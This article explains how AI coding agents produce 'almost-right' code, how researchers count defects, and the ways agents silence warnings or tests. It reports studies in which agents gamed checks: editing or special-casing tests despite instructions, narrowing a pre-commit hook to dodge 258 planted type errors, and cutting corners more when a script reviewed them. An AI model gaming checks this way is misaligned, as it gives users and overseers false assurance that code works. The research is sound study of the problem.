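# Almost-right code from AI agents: silenced warnings, hidden defects, and how its defect rate compares with human code

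## What almost-right code is and how defects in it are counted

An AI coding agent is a system that reads a software repository (a project's files and their recorded history), edits the files, runs commands and submits the result with little human direction. Widely used agents include OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Agents normally submit their work as a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can discuss and amend before they merge it into the main code or close it. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, keeps PRs and their discussions public, so most field research on the quality of agents' code is based on PRs.

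Almost-right code looks correct and passes the available checks but is wrong in some case that matters. Human programmers have always written it. Researchers disagree about whether agents write more of it, and part of the disagreement comes from how they count defects.

### From task to merged pull request

Suppose an online shop lists its products ten to a page, and a maintainer asks an agent to put page numbers under the list. The agent finds the code that draws the list and adds a function to work out how many pages there are:

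```python
def page_count(items: int, per_page: int) -> int:
    """Return the number of pages needed to show all items."""
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. For 95 items that gives 9, and adding one page for the leftover five gives the correct total of ten. The agent writes two tests, one with 95 items and one with 7. Both pass, and the agent opens a pull request.

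Type checkers and linters are forms of static analysis, which means they inspect code for faults without running it. A type checker compares the kinds of value that go in and out. The function is declared to return a whole number and does, so the type checker reports nothing. A linter looks for patterns that often go with mistakes or untidiness, such as an unused variable, and finds none here. Tests do run the code, but only on inputs that somebody chose. Continuous integration, or CI, is a service that repeats all these checks on a clean machine whenever someone opens or updates a PR, which catches code that works only on its author's computer. CI applies only the project's own settings, so if those exclude a file from linting, CI will pass the file.

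That leaves the human reviewer, who reads the diff (the lines added and removed) and can check whether the function does what the shop needs. A careful reviewer might try 100 items and find that the function returns 11 pages, the last of which is empty.

If nobody tries 100 products, the PR gets merged with a latent defect, which is a fault in the code that has not yet caused a visible failure. It stays latent until the number of products is a multiple of ten.

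Many agent PRs get no visible human attention. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers agent PRs opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in fairly popular projects. Only 24.2% received a formal review, and 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Some maintainers will have read a diff and merged it without leaving a review or comment, so these figures understate how many PRs were read by an unknown amount.

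The defect in the page counter is an honest mistake. An agent can also get clean check results by silencing, which is any change that makes a warning, an error or a failing test disappear without removing its cause. One form is suppression, an instruction in the code or its configuration that stops an analysis tool from reporting a warning.

### "Almost right, but not quite"

The phrase "almost right" comes from an answer option in the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Respondents could select more than one problem or frustration they had encountered when using AI tools. Of the 31,476 who replied, 66% selected "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", the most common complaint. The second most common, at 45.2%, was the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code. Only 4% reported no problems.

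The 66% is the share of respondents who had run into the problem, though people often quote it as an error rate. Someone who met the problem once counts the same as someone who meets it daily. The question also covered AI tools of every kind, at a time when only about 31% of respondents used agents at work. The respondents are not a random sample of developers either, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out.

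Stack Overflow published the next edition, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), on October 6, 2026. Its nearest headline result concerns trust. 48.0% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Almost-right code is hard to verify easily. Stack Overflow adds up everyone with some degree of trust to get 87%, and compares this with 31% in 2025. The two totals aren't comparable, because the 2026 answers include "low-risk work tasks only" as a kind of trust, while the 2025 scale ran from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with no such conditions.

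Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work, and 61% said that AI often produces code that looks correct but is unreliable, according to the Japanese trade site @IT in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). Sonar sells code-quality tools, so it has an interest in the result.

### Five things researchers count

Surveys record impressions, so researchers measure defect rates by counting the traces that defects leave in a project's records. Nearly all the field studies count one or more of five kinds of trace.

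Static-analysis issues are the easiest to collect. A researcher runs an analysis tool on the code before and after a change and counts the new warnings. Longer changes tend to produce more warnings, so the usual figure is issue density, the number of issues per thousand changed lines. One issue in a 50-line change gives a density of 20. Some warnings point to real bugs, but many point to code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Code smells are a sign of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. Because the count combines bugs and smells, a high density may be a poor guide to whether the program works. The tools would also report no issues for the page counter, or for a real fault whose warning the agent had suppressed.

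Reviewers can catch defects that no tool checks for, such as a misunderstanding of what the shop wanted. But if defects are counted by review comments, a PR that nobody reviewed counts as having none.

A follow-up fix is a later change that repairs something an earlier merged change introduced. The number found depends heavily on which later changes qualify, as Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) show in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They took merged agent PRs from late December 2024 to mid-2025 and looked for any later PR labelled "fix" that was merged in the same repository within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files, excluding files such as changelogs that nearly every PR touches. Of 4,505 agent PRs, 22.9% had such a candidate. To check whether the candidates really repaired the earlier changes, two people labelled 50 pairs by hand, agreeing on 45, and a language model labelled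 the rest. One of the two people then rechecked a sample and confirmed 90% of the model's "direct fix" labels in it. After this check, the share fell to 4.5%. Counting every later fix that touches the same file can therefore give five times as many defects as checking what each fix repaired. Even the stricter count misses repairs made after day 30, in a different file, or as part of a PR labelled as a new feature.

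A revert is a later change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts are easy to find because Git, the program that most projects use to record their history, has a revert command that writes a standard message. But they are a narrow measure of defects. A team that finds the empty eleventh page will probably correct one line and keep the rest of the change, which doesn't count as a revert. Teams also revert sound code, for example because it clashed with a release.

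The last measure is the bug-inducing change, a change to which a later bug fix is traced back through the file history. The usual method is SZZ, an algorithm named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. Here is an invented history of the page counter in three commits (a commit is one recorded step in a project's history):

| Commit | Date | What it changes |
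|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 3 | The agent adds `page_count`, with the line `return items // per_page + 1` |
| 2 | March 10 | A developer adds a separate function that draws the page links |
| 3 | April 2 | A developer changes the line to `return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page`, with the message "Fix empty last page" |

SZZ starts from commit 3, which it identifies as a bug fix by the word "fix" or a link to a bug report. It lists the old lines that commit 3 removed or replaced, in this case just one. Git's "blame" command then finds the last commit to touch that line before the fix, which is commit 1. SZZ correctly marks commit 1 as bug-inducing.

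If the developer in commit 2 had also renamed `items` to `total` throughout the file, the faulty line would carry the date and author of commit 2, and basic SZZ would attribute the bug to someone who never touched the arithmetic. Later versions of the algorithm skip blank lines, comments and some renamings, which partly solves this problem. It is harder to handle fixes that only add lines, such as a check for `per_page` being zero, because there is no old line to trace and SZZ cannot identify the commit that introduced the bug.

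Follow-up fixes, reverts and SZZ also all depend on somebody noticing the fault. A project with thousands of users will record more repairs than an abandoned one with the same defects, so a fair comparison of agents with humans has to use code from the same projects.

### Reading an odds ratio

Studies often express such a comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. With invented figures:

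| | Needed a later fix | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agent PRs | 20 | 80 | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| 100 human PRs | 10 | 90 | 10/90 = 0.11 |

Dividing the agents' odds by the humans' gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Agent PRs were twice as likely to need a fix, not 2.25 times, because the probabilities are 20% and 10%. The odds ratio gets closer to the ratio of probabilities as the outcome gets rarer. With 2 fixes in 100 against 1 in 100, the odds ratio is 2.02.

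Real defect counts are usually in that rare range. For PRs merged up to June 28, 2025, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes after 74 of 2,012 agent merges and 95 of 4,063 human ones, an odds ratio of about 1.59. When they compared the two groups within each of the 218 repositories that had both kinds of PR and pooled the results, the odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference, but not by much. The absolute difference is small, with fixes after 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human ones, or between one and two extra fixes per hundred merges.

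### AIDev, the dataset behind many of the studies

Those PRs came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' PRs on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) first described the collection and counted 456,535 PRs. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a later release with 932,791 PRs from 116,211 repositories.

Most researchers use a much smaller, curated subset of AIDev, which has 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity). *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) still uses this subset because it is the only tier with the diffs and commit details needed to reconstruct a PR. Its PRs date from December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025, so even recent studies that use the subset are measuring AIDev code no newer than that.

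The counts below come from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also describes how each agent gets its work. The branch names and the Claude signature come from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026).

| Agent | PRs in the subset | Share | What marks the PR as the agent's | How the agent gets a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 64.9% | Branch name starting with "codex/" | A developer starts it directly |
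| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 14.8% | Its own bot account | A maintainer assigns it an issue |
| Devin | 4,827 | 14.4% | Its own bot account | Through Slack or a web page |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 4.6% | Branch name starting with "cursor/" | A developer starts it directly |
| Claude Code | 459 | 1.4% | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the description | A developer starts it directly |

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs through the account of the developer who launched them, so these studies identify such PRs by a branch name or a line of text that the developer can change. They call a PR with one of these markers an "agent PR" and any other PR a "human PR", so some human PRs will contain AI-written code.

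Codex produced nearly two thirds of the PRs in the subset, all in less than eleven weeks, because OpenAI released it on May 16, 2025, and the subset ends on July 30. Results for "agents" in AIDev therefore mostly describe early Codex. Claude Code has so few PRs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could follow only 63 of its merges for a full 30 days.

The agents also did different kinds of work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that Codex opened 10,019 PRs for new features and 4,338 for bug fixes, while Copilot opened 1,661 for features and 1,993 for fixes. A ranking of the agents by defects therefore partly reflects the tasks people gave them.

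For comparison, AIDev includes 6,618 human PRs. It has no commit-level data for them, so *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used data collected separately from GitHub to compare the two groups. The human PRs come from repositories with at least 500 stars, while the threshold for the curated subset of agent PRs is 100. Papers use the name "AIDev-pop" for both cut-offs, so the name alone does not identify which projects a study covers. The merged human PRs end on June 28, 2025, so they overlap with Codex PRs for only about six weeks.

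## The ways an agent can silence a problem

Suppose a shop's website has to add up an order of three items. The mug costs 20, the bowl 30 and the lamp 45, so the customer should see a total of 95. But the lamp's price failed to load, and the program holds `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", in its place. This is the code that does the adding:

```python
@dataclass
class Item:
    name: str
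    price: int | None  # None if the price did not load

def order_total(items: list[Item]) -> int:
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total
```

The declaration `int | None` means a price is either a whole number or missing. Mypy, a widely used type checker for Python, therefore reports an error on the line that adds the price to the total. The warning is right, because when the program reaches the lamp, Python cannot add `None` to 50 and stops with an error.

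A real repair has to get the price, or refuse to give a total without it:

```python
    for item in items:
        price = item.price
        if price is None:
            price = fetch_price(item.name)  # raises an error if it fails again
        total += price
```

Here `fetch_price` looks up the lamp's price in the price list a second time. If it gets 45, the customer sees a total of 95. If it fails, the checkout page can show that the total isn't available yet. Mypy reports no errors, because `price` is always a number by the time the code adds it. An agent can also get a clean report by writing code that never gets the lamp's actual price.

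### Silencing the missing price

The shortest way is an inline suppression, a comment that makes the tool skip a line:

```python
        total += item.price  # type: ignore
```

Mypy now reports nothing. Python ignores comments, so the program runs exactly as before, and the customer gets an error page instead of the total. Other tools have their own comments for silencing warnings. Python linters such as Flake8 use `# noqa`, the JavaScript linter ESLint uses `eslint-disable`, and the compiler for TypeScript (JavaScript with types added) uses `@ts-ignore`.

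The same suppression does different damage in TypeScript, because JavaScript doesn't stop when it adds a missing value to a number. If the missing price is stored as `undefined`, the customer sees a total of "NaN", short for "not a number". If it is stored as `null`, JavaScript treats it as zero and the customer sees 50.

An agent can also change the type that the checker works with. In TypeScript, the type `any` switches off checking for a value:

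```typescript
total += item.price as any;
```

The compiler reports nothing and the customer sees "NaN" or 50, as before. Writing `item.price!` has the same effect, because the exclamation mark is a non-null assertion, the programmer's promise that the value is there. Python's nearest equivalent is `cast(int, item.price)`, which changes nothing when the program runs, so the page still crashes. All of these look like ordinary code, with no word such as "ignore" to alert a reviewer. Using `any` does the most harm in a declaration. If the agent changes the definition of an item to `price: any`, the compiler stops checking prices everywhere, including in the function that calculates tax.

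An agent that runs the program after suppressing the warning will see the crash, and can get rid of that too with a catch-all exception handler:

```python
    for item in items:
        try:
            total += item.price  # type: ignore
        except Exception:
            continue
```

When a line in the `try` block fails, Python jumps to the `except` block, which here moves on to the next item. The customer sees a total of 50 and gets the lamp for free. This is worse for the shop than the crash, because nobody sees an error message. `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, so it would also hide a misspelt variable name. The agent still needs the comment, since mypy checks the line even inside a `try`. Pylint, another Python linter, would warn that the exception type is too broad, and the agent may have to suppress that warning too.

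There is a tidier version that needs neither a comment nor a handler:

```python
        total += item.price or 0
```

Mypy accepts this line, because the result is always a number. The customer still sees 50.

Catch-all handling is the most common code smell researchers have found in AI-written commits, and tests seldom run the code inside such blocks. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured which lines the tests ran in merged agent PRs from AIDev. In Java, tests missed 86.0% of the lines that agents had added in try-catch blocks, compared with 16.1% of the lines that assign a value, but there were only 43 such try-catch lines. In Python, tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 try-catch lines, but they also missed 63.1% of assignments.

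The agent can also leave the code alone and loosen the type checker's configuration:

```ini
[mypy]
strict_optional = False
```

With this setting, mypy accepts `None` wherever it expects some other type. The TypeScript counterpart is `"strictNullChecks": false`. The warning about the lamp disappears, along with every other warning of that kind in the project, including those that later code would have triggered. The customer gets the same error page as with the inline suppression.

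Tests can be silenced as well. Suppose the project has a test for exactly this case, with a stand-in price list in which the lamp costs 45:

```python
def test_total_when_a_price_is_missing():
    items = [Item("mug", 20), Item("bowl", 30), Item("lamp", None)]
    assert order_total(items) == 95
```

The version with the catch-all handler returns 50, so the test fails. If the agent puts `@pytest.mark.skip` above the test, the test runner reports one skipped test and no failures. The agent can also weaken the assertion, the line that checks the result, by changing `== 95` to `> 0` or `== 50`. The test then passes, but the customer still sees 50. A test that asserts `== 50` is worse than no test, because it will fail when somebody fixes the total.

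The last way is to delete the feature, which researchers have also studied in experiments. The agent removes `order_total`, its tests and the part of the page that displays the total. No tool reports a problem because the code it would check is gone, but the customer sees an order without a total.

### What each change leaves in the diff

| Change | What a reviewer can see | What a text search can find |
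|---|---|---|
| Inline suppression | A comment on the affected line | The comment, by its fixed wording |
| `any`, a cast or `!` | A few characters of ordinary code | The construct, along with many harmless uses |
| Catch-all handler | A new `try` block | The handler, but not which errors it hides |
| `or 0` | A few characters of ordinary code | Almost nothing useful |
| Loosened configuration | A line in a settings file, and nothing near the total | The setting, if the search includes such files |
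| Skipped test | A marker above the test | The marker |
| Weakened assertion | A changed number or symbol in a test | A changed assertion, like any legitimate update |
| Deleted feature | Removed lines, perhaps many | Removed code, like any clean-up |

Researchers who study thousands of pull requests depend on the right-hand column. They can count suppression comments and uses of `any` fairly easily, but judging whether a line such as `or 0` hides a problem requires someone who knows what the program should do.

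### When suppression is correct

Even a perfect count of suppressions would not be a count of hidden problems, because some warnings are wrong. Suppose the checkout code turns away any order with a missing price before it calls `order_total`. `None` can then never reach the addition, but mypy reports the same error, because it does not carry that fact over from the checkout code. A suppression is now reasonable:

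```python
        total += item.price  # type: ignore[operator]  # checkout() rejects unpriced orders
```

The word in square brackets limits the suppression to one kind of error, so mypy can still report a different mistake on the same line. The second comment gives the reason for the suppression. Whether the suppression is right depends entirely on code elsewhere, so a reviewer who looks only at the diff cannot check it.

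Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, built an agent that has to make this judgment before it edits anything. CodeCureAgent takes warnings one at a time from SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, in Java projects. Its first stage reads the documentation for the rule, searches the project for relevant code and then answers three questions:

1. Does the rule really apply here?
2. Might the developer have broken it on purpose?
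3. Can the code be changed to satisfy the rule without breaking anything?

It uses the answers to classify the warning as true or false. A second stage repairs the code if the warning is true and suppresses the warning if it is false. For the lamp in the original code, the answers would be yes, no and yes, so the second stage would repair the code.

CodeCureAgent rightly suppressed a warning about a function called `compareNewerIsGreater`, which calls `compareNewerIsLower` with the two arguments swapped. SonarQube had reported the swap as a likely mistake. CodeCureAgent looked up where the project used both functions, concluded that the swap was deliberate and added a comment saying so. Joos and colleagues also describe a warning that a class field was unused. The rule's documentation advises deleting such fields, but a library was using this one to generate code, so deleting it would have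 broken the program.

CodeCureAgent was instructed to prefer a comment on a single line to an annotation on a whole method or class when suppressing a warning, because the annotation can also hide warnings about code that someone adds later. The drawback with SonarQube is that its line comment, `//NOSONAR`, hides every kind of warning on the line, whereas the annotation names a particular rule.

After each edit, CodeCureAgent builds the project, reruns SonarQube to confirm that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. These checks catch many bad repairs, and without them 249 of the 1,000 edits in the evaluation would have been faulty. But they rarely catch a mistaken suppression, because suppressing a warning always removes it and never changes a test result. CodeCureAgent classified 304 of the 1,000 warnings as false, and 303 of the resulting suppressions passed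 every check.

One of the researchers then checked 291 of the verdicts by hand. Of the 191 warnings that CodeCureAgent had classified as valid, 5 were false. Of the 100 it had classified as false and silenced, 19 were valid, and at least 18 of those 19 suppressions had passed the checks. Joos and colleagues consider this the milder error because a suppression doesn't change the program's behavior. But it does remove a warning that might have led someone to the fault.

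The 19% error rate can't be generalized to all agents. The sample contained one warning for each of 291 rules, so rare rules counted as much as common ones, and the model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. But CodeCureAgent was designed to determine whether each warning was real, a step that an agent told only to make the checks pass doesn't have.

### How often people suppress warnings

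Human programmers also suppress a lot of warnings. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, searched 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint. They found 7,357 suppressions in 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per thousand lines. Fourteen of the projects had none, while one, Salt, had 3,200.

| Kind of warning suppressed in the Python projects | Share |
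|---|---|
| Broken conventions, such as naming rules | 35.5% |
| Exception type too broad | 18.4% |
| Unused code | 13.9% |
| Possible runtime error or bug | 10.4% |
| Undefined element | 10.3% |
| Code complexity | 6.1% |
| Redundant code | 2.7% |
| Security | 0.5% |
| Other | 2.2% |

Most of these warnings concern tidiness, but about one in ten may point to a bug. The second row covers handlers like the one that gave away the lamp, so people also write such handlers and then suppress the linter's warning.

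To learn why developers suppress warnings, Hu and colleagues classified 206 suppressed warnings in the Python projects by reading commit histories and writing to developers. In 100 cases, the developers had understood the warning and agreed with it but decided not to act, usually because the project followed its own convention. Another 63 were false positives. Human developers therefore typically suppress a warning because they prefer a different style or because the tool is wrong.

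The same researchers also studied Java and JavaScript, but only in 46 student projects. There, "suppressed" means the students left a warning unfixed and explained why in a report, so the code itself may have no comment about it. The students left 61 warnings in Java, 86.9% of them about conventions, and 179 in JavaScript, 53.1% of them about undefined elements. Neither count is a useful guide to how often professionals add suppressions in those languages.

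Suppressions also go out of date. In ten of the Python projects, Hu and colleagues found that 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer hid a warning. This happens when, for example, someone corrects a badly named class but leaves the comment that suppressed the warning about the old name. In 99 of the 952 cases, the suppression stopped working because Pylint's developers renamed the warning and the projects kept the old name in their comments.

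A leftover suppression comment can start hiding warnings again. The researchers found 59 suppressions that came to hide more warnings than they did originally, including six that had at some point hidden nothing. In one file, a comment on line 15 first covered three warnings and later covered 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people edited the file when the suppression was added and when the extra warnings appeared. An agent's suppression can therefore hide someone else's mistake months after the PR is merged.

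These figures describe suppressions that accumulated in the code over years, so they are not directly comparable with the number agents add per PR. They also leave out warnings that a project turns off in its settings files, as 26 of the 46 projects did.

### Agents and humans in TypeScript

TypeScript is the only language with a published comparison of how often agents and humans bypass type checks. Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, started with 33,596 agent PRs and 5,080 human PRs from AIDev, so the agents' code dates from July 2025 or earlier. To find PRs that changed how TypeScript code uses types, they first searched for type-related words and syntax, which left 1,083 agent PRs and 655 human ones. GPT-4o then classified each remaining PR and a second GPT-4o step checked the decision, which left 545 agent PRs and 269 human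 ones. On 50 PRs that two researchers had labelled by hand, the text search found 85% of the relevant ones.

Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per PR, and humans 0.24 times. The headline result, that agents were 9 times as likely as humans to introduce `any`, is the ratio of these averages. It doesn't follow that 9 times as many agent PRs contained an `any`. If one PR in ten added 22 of them and the other nine added none, the average would be 2.2.

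Lee and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the data) of 0.32, which is usually considered small. Since the averages differ by 1.92, the standard deviation is about 6, almost three times the agents' average. No PR can add fewer than zero `any`s, so a minority of PRs with very many of them probably accounts for much of the total.

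The ratio also isn't adjusted for the size of the PRs. Depending on the agent, agent PRs used an average of 5.50 to 6.74 different advanced type features, compared with 2.66 in human PRs. The agent PRs may have contained more code, or code that relied more heavily on types, which would explain some of the extra `any`s. The same differences could partly explain why agents more often used non-null assertions and type assertions (the `as` in `as any`), which also bypass checks.

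Cursor added 2.46 `any`s for each one it removed and Codex added 2.34, while Copilot removed more than it added. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize getting code to compile over sound types. Their counts are consistent with that, but the researchers didn't record whether there was a warning before the agent wrote `any`. Some of these `any`s will have silenced warnings, and others will be loose typing in new code that had never produced one.

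Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agent PRs and 25.3% of the human ones, and rejected 42.6% and 2.6%. The remaining PRs, 11.6% of the agents' and 72.1% of the humans', had neither outcome, and the paper does not explain what happened to them. Among PRs that did get a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the humans'. The agents' higher overall acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers don't mind the bypasses or don't notice them.

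Broader comparisons also show lower merge rates for agents than for humans. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which covers only closed PRs in AIDev, in all languages, gives merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for humans. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which covers PRs from before September 2025, reports 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for humans. The 1.8 figure is therefore poor evidence that reviewers prefer agents' TypeScript or are lenient about `any`.

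As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of how often agents and people add suppression comments, such as `# type: ignore` and `eslint-disable`, or loosen settings in any programming language.

### Weakened and deleted tests

There is more data on tests, though much of it measures something other than silencing. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agent PRs in AIDev that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. A PR in which an agent changed the expected total in a test file from 95 to 50 would count toward that share.

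Dipongkor and colleagues came closer to the question. They looked at Java PRs in which the agent had changed tests without increasing the share of its own new code that tests ran. In the PRs where existing tests didn't already cover that code fully, agents had deleted 82 tests and added 31. This is weak evidence that agents get rid of inconvenient tests. The counts come from at most 41 PRs, selected because their tests added no coverage, and PRs that mainly delete tests are bound to be common in such a group. Developers also delete tests for good reasons, such as when they remove the code being tested, and the researchers had no human PRs for comparison.

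*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, with far more data and newer code. It covers 114,134 PRs merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026, and 18,375 of those PRs showed traces of an agent. The study compared agent and human PRs within the same repository and adjusted for the size of the change. On this evidence, agents delete tests less often than people do. Among PRs that changed only tests, 4.6% of agent PRs in a typical repository deleted one, against 8.1% of human PRs. The gap was smaller for tests of code that the same PR had changed, with 3.7% for agents and 4.6% for people. A PR in which an agent deleted `order_total` along with its tests would fall into this second group.

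Milanese and colleagues also counted tests that lost every assertion of their own. Such a test can fail only if the code crashes, so it would pass whether the total was 95 or 50. This happened to 0.79% of the tests that agents modified (458 tests) and 0.49% of those that humans modified (1,658 tests). The overall rate was higher for agents, but the losses were concentrated in a few projects, and the statistical model estimates that in a typical repository agents are far less likely than humans to remove all of a test's assertions. In seven repositories, agents were clearly more likely to do so, and in none were they clearly less likely. Some cases may be harmless, because moving the checks into a shared helper function also leaves a test without assertions of its own. The researchers conclude that their data don't establish whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

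The subtler edit, from `== 95` to `== 50`, is even harder to count. This study would count it as a rewritten assertion. In a typical repository, agents removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified and humans in 13.9%, but those figures include every case where the expected result had changed for a good reason. Agents were more likely than humans to add an assertion to a test they were modifying (23.5% against 19.6%), though those figures also include rewritten assertions. The study covers only merged PRs, so it leaves out any weakened test that led a reviewer to reject the PR.

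## Why agents silence problems instead of fixing them

Silencing has three plausible explanations. Training and feedback may reward agents for passing a check, regardless of how they do it. Agents may lack the context to know what the right behavior is. Or they may copy habits that are common in human code. All three could be true at once, but nearly all the experiments concern the first. The evidence on missing context is indirect, and there is hardly any on copied habits.

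### A repair and a silenced error get the same result

A coding agent works in a loop. It edits the code, runs the checks, reads the errors and edits again, until nothing fails or it runs out of time. For the shop's order total, the first run of mypy prints something like this:

```text
orders.py:12: error: Unsupported operand types for + ("int" and "None")  [operator]
```

Suppose the agent now makes a real repair and looks up the lamp's price a second time. The next run prints:

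```text
Success: no issues found in 1 source file
```

If the agent instead adds a suppression comment or counts the missing price as zero, mypy prints the same line. All three versions also pass the tests, unless a test covers a missing price. The difference appears only at checkout, after the agent has finished.

The three edits take very different amounts of work. Suppressing the warning takes a single comment, while fixing the problem requires the agent to find out where prices come from, whether the program can fetch one again, and what the page should show if that fails.

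Training can teach a model to silence errors instead of fixing them. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends only on whether the checks pass, silencing an error scores as high as fixing it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on simple tasks with scoring that was easy to game. The models then gamed more complex tasks, and sometimes changed the code that calculated their own reward.

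Agent PRs that pass their checks are also more likely to be merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the agent PRs in the curated part of AIDev, which ends in July 2025. Each additional failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. This is only a correlation, and a PR that fails several checks may well have other faults. But people who judge agents by how many of their PRs get merged will tend to favor agents that get the checks to pass.

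### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong and colleagues measured how often models game tests by writing coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. In the shop example, the prices would stay at 20, 30 and 45, but the test would require a total of 96. No correct program can pass, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real issues from open-source Python projects, and LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained programming puzzles. A language model created two altered versions of the tests, one with a single expected value changed and the other with an added check that contradicted an existing one. Each version had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench puzzles. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that both the unchanged code and the project's own fix failed the altered tests. The agents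 could open and edit the test files, but they were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

All eight models were from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one value changed, but only 2.9% of the puzzles altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the result it required.

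The researchers also tried adding a way out, a phrase the agent could submit to end the task and call for a human. These are the results on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks:

| Model | Cheating rate | With a way to call for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | A much smaller drop than for the other two |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

In the setup behind the first column, the prompt told agents to stop if a test was wrong, but the program running them answered each failed submission with more test results and another turn. The large drop for the two OpenAI models suggests that much of their gaming happened because passing was the only way to finish.

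Other variations also point to feedback as a cause. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. When they let agents submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. The increase is modest, so repeated feedback strengthens an existing tendency to cheat.

The wording of the task mattered far more, at least for the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory checks under the loosest prompt, which asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests. It cheated on 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. Both GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt merely left out the words "and pass all tests". On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

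Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even taking a shortcut in a large codebase requires some understanding of the code.

### A project with 258 type errors

The experiment closest to a silenced warning comes from *Why do models task game*, a 2026 investigation of several models. The researchers gave DeepSeek v4 Pro a Python project and asked it to write a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before recording a commit. The hook had to run mypy on all Python files in the source folder and block the commit if it found any errors. The agent then had to commit one small new file and make sure the commit passed.

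The researchers had planted 258 type errors in the folder, so a correct hook would block the commit until the agent had fixed them all. In 69 of 100 runs the agent didn't fix them. It typically wrote a hook that checked only the files in the current commit, so the commit passed despite the errors.

In some of these runs, the agent may have conveniently misread the instruction, since it often reasoned that "all Python files" could mean all the files in the commit. But its behavior also depended on who would review the hook. It took shortcuts less often when the prompt said the reviewer was a senior engineer. The drop was smaller when the prompt described the reviewer as a simple text-matching script, and the agent's written reasoning then often included guesses about which text the script would look for.

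The researchers also gave DeepSeek v4 Pro a programming exercise with six tests, one of which was incorrect. The model gamed the incorrect test more often when the score was all or nothing than when passing five tests earned five sixths of the points. CI is usually all or nothing too. A required type check still fails if an agent fixes 257 of the 258 errors.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

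A model can game a test often enough to spoil the measurement of what it can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported this problem on June 26 after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

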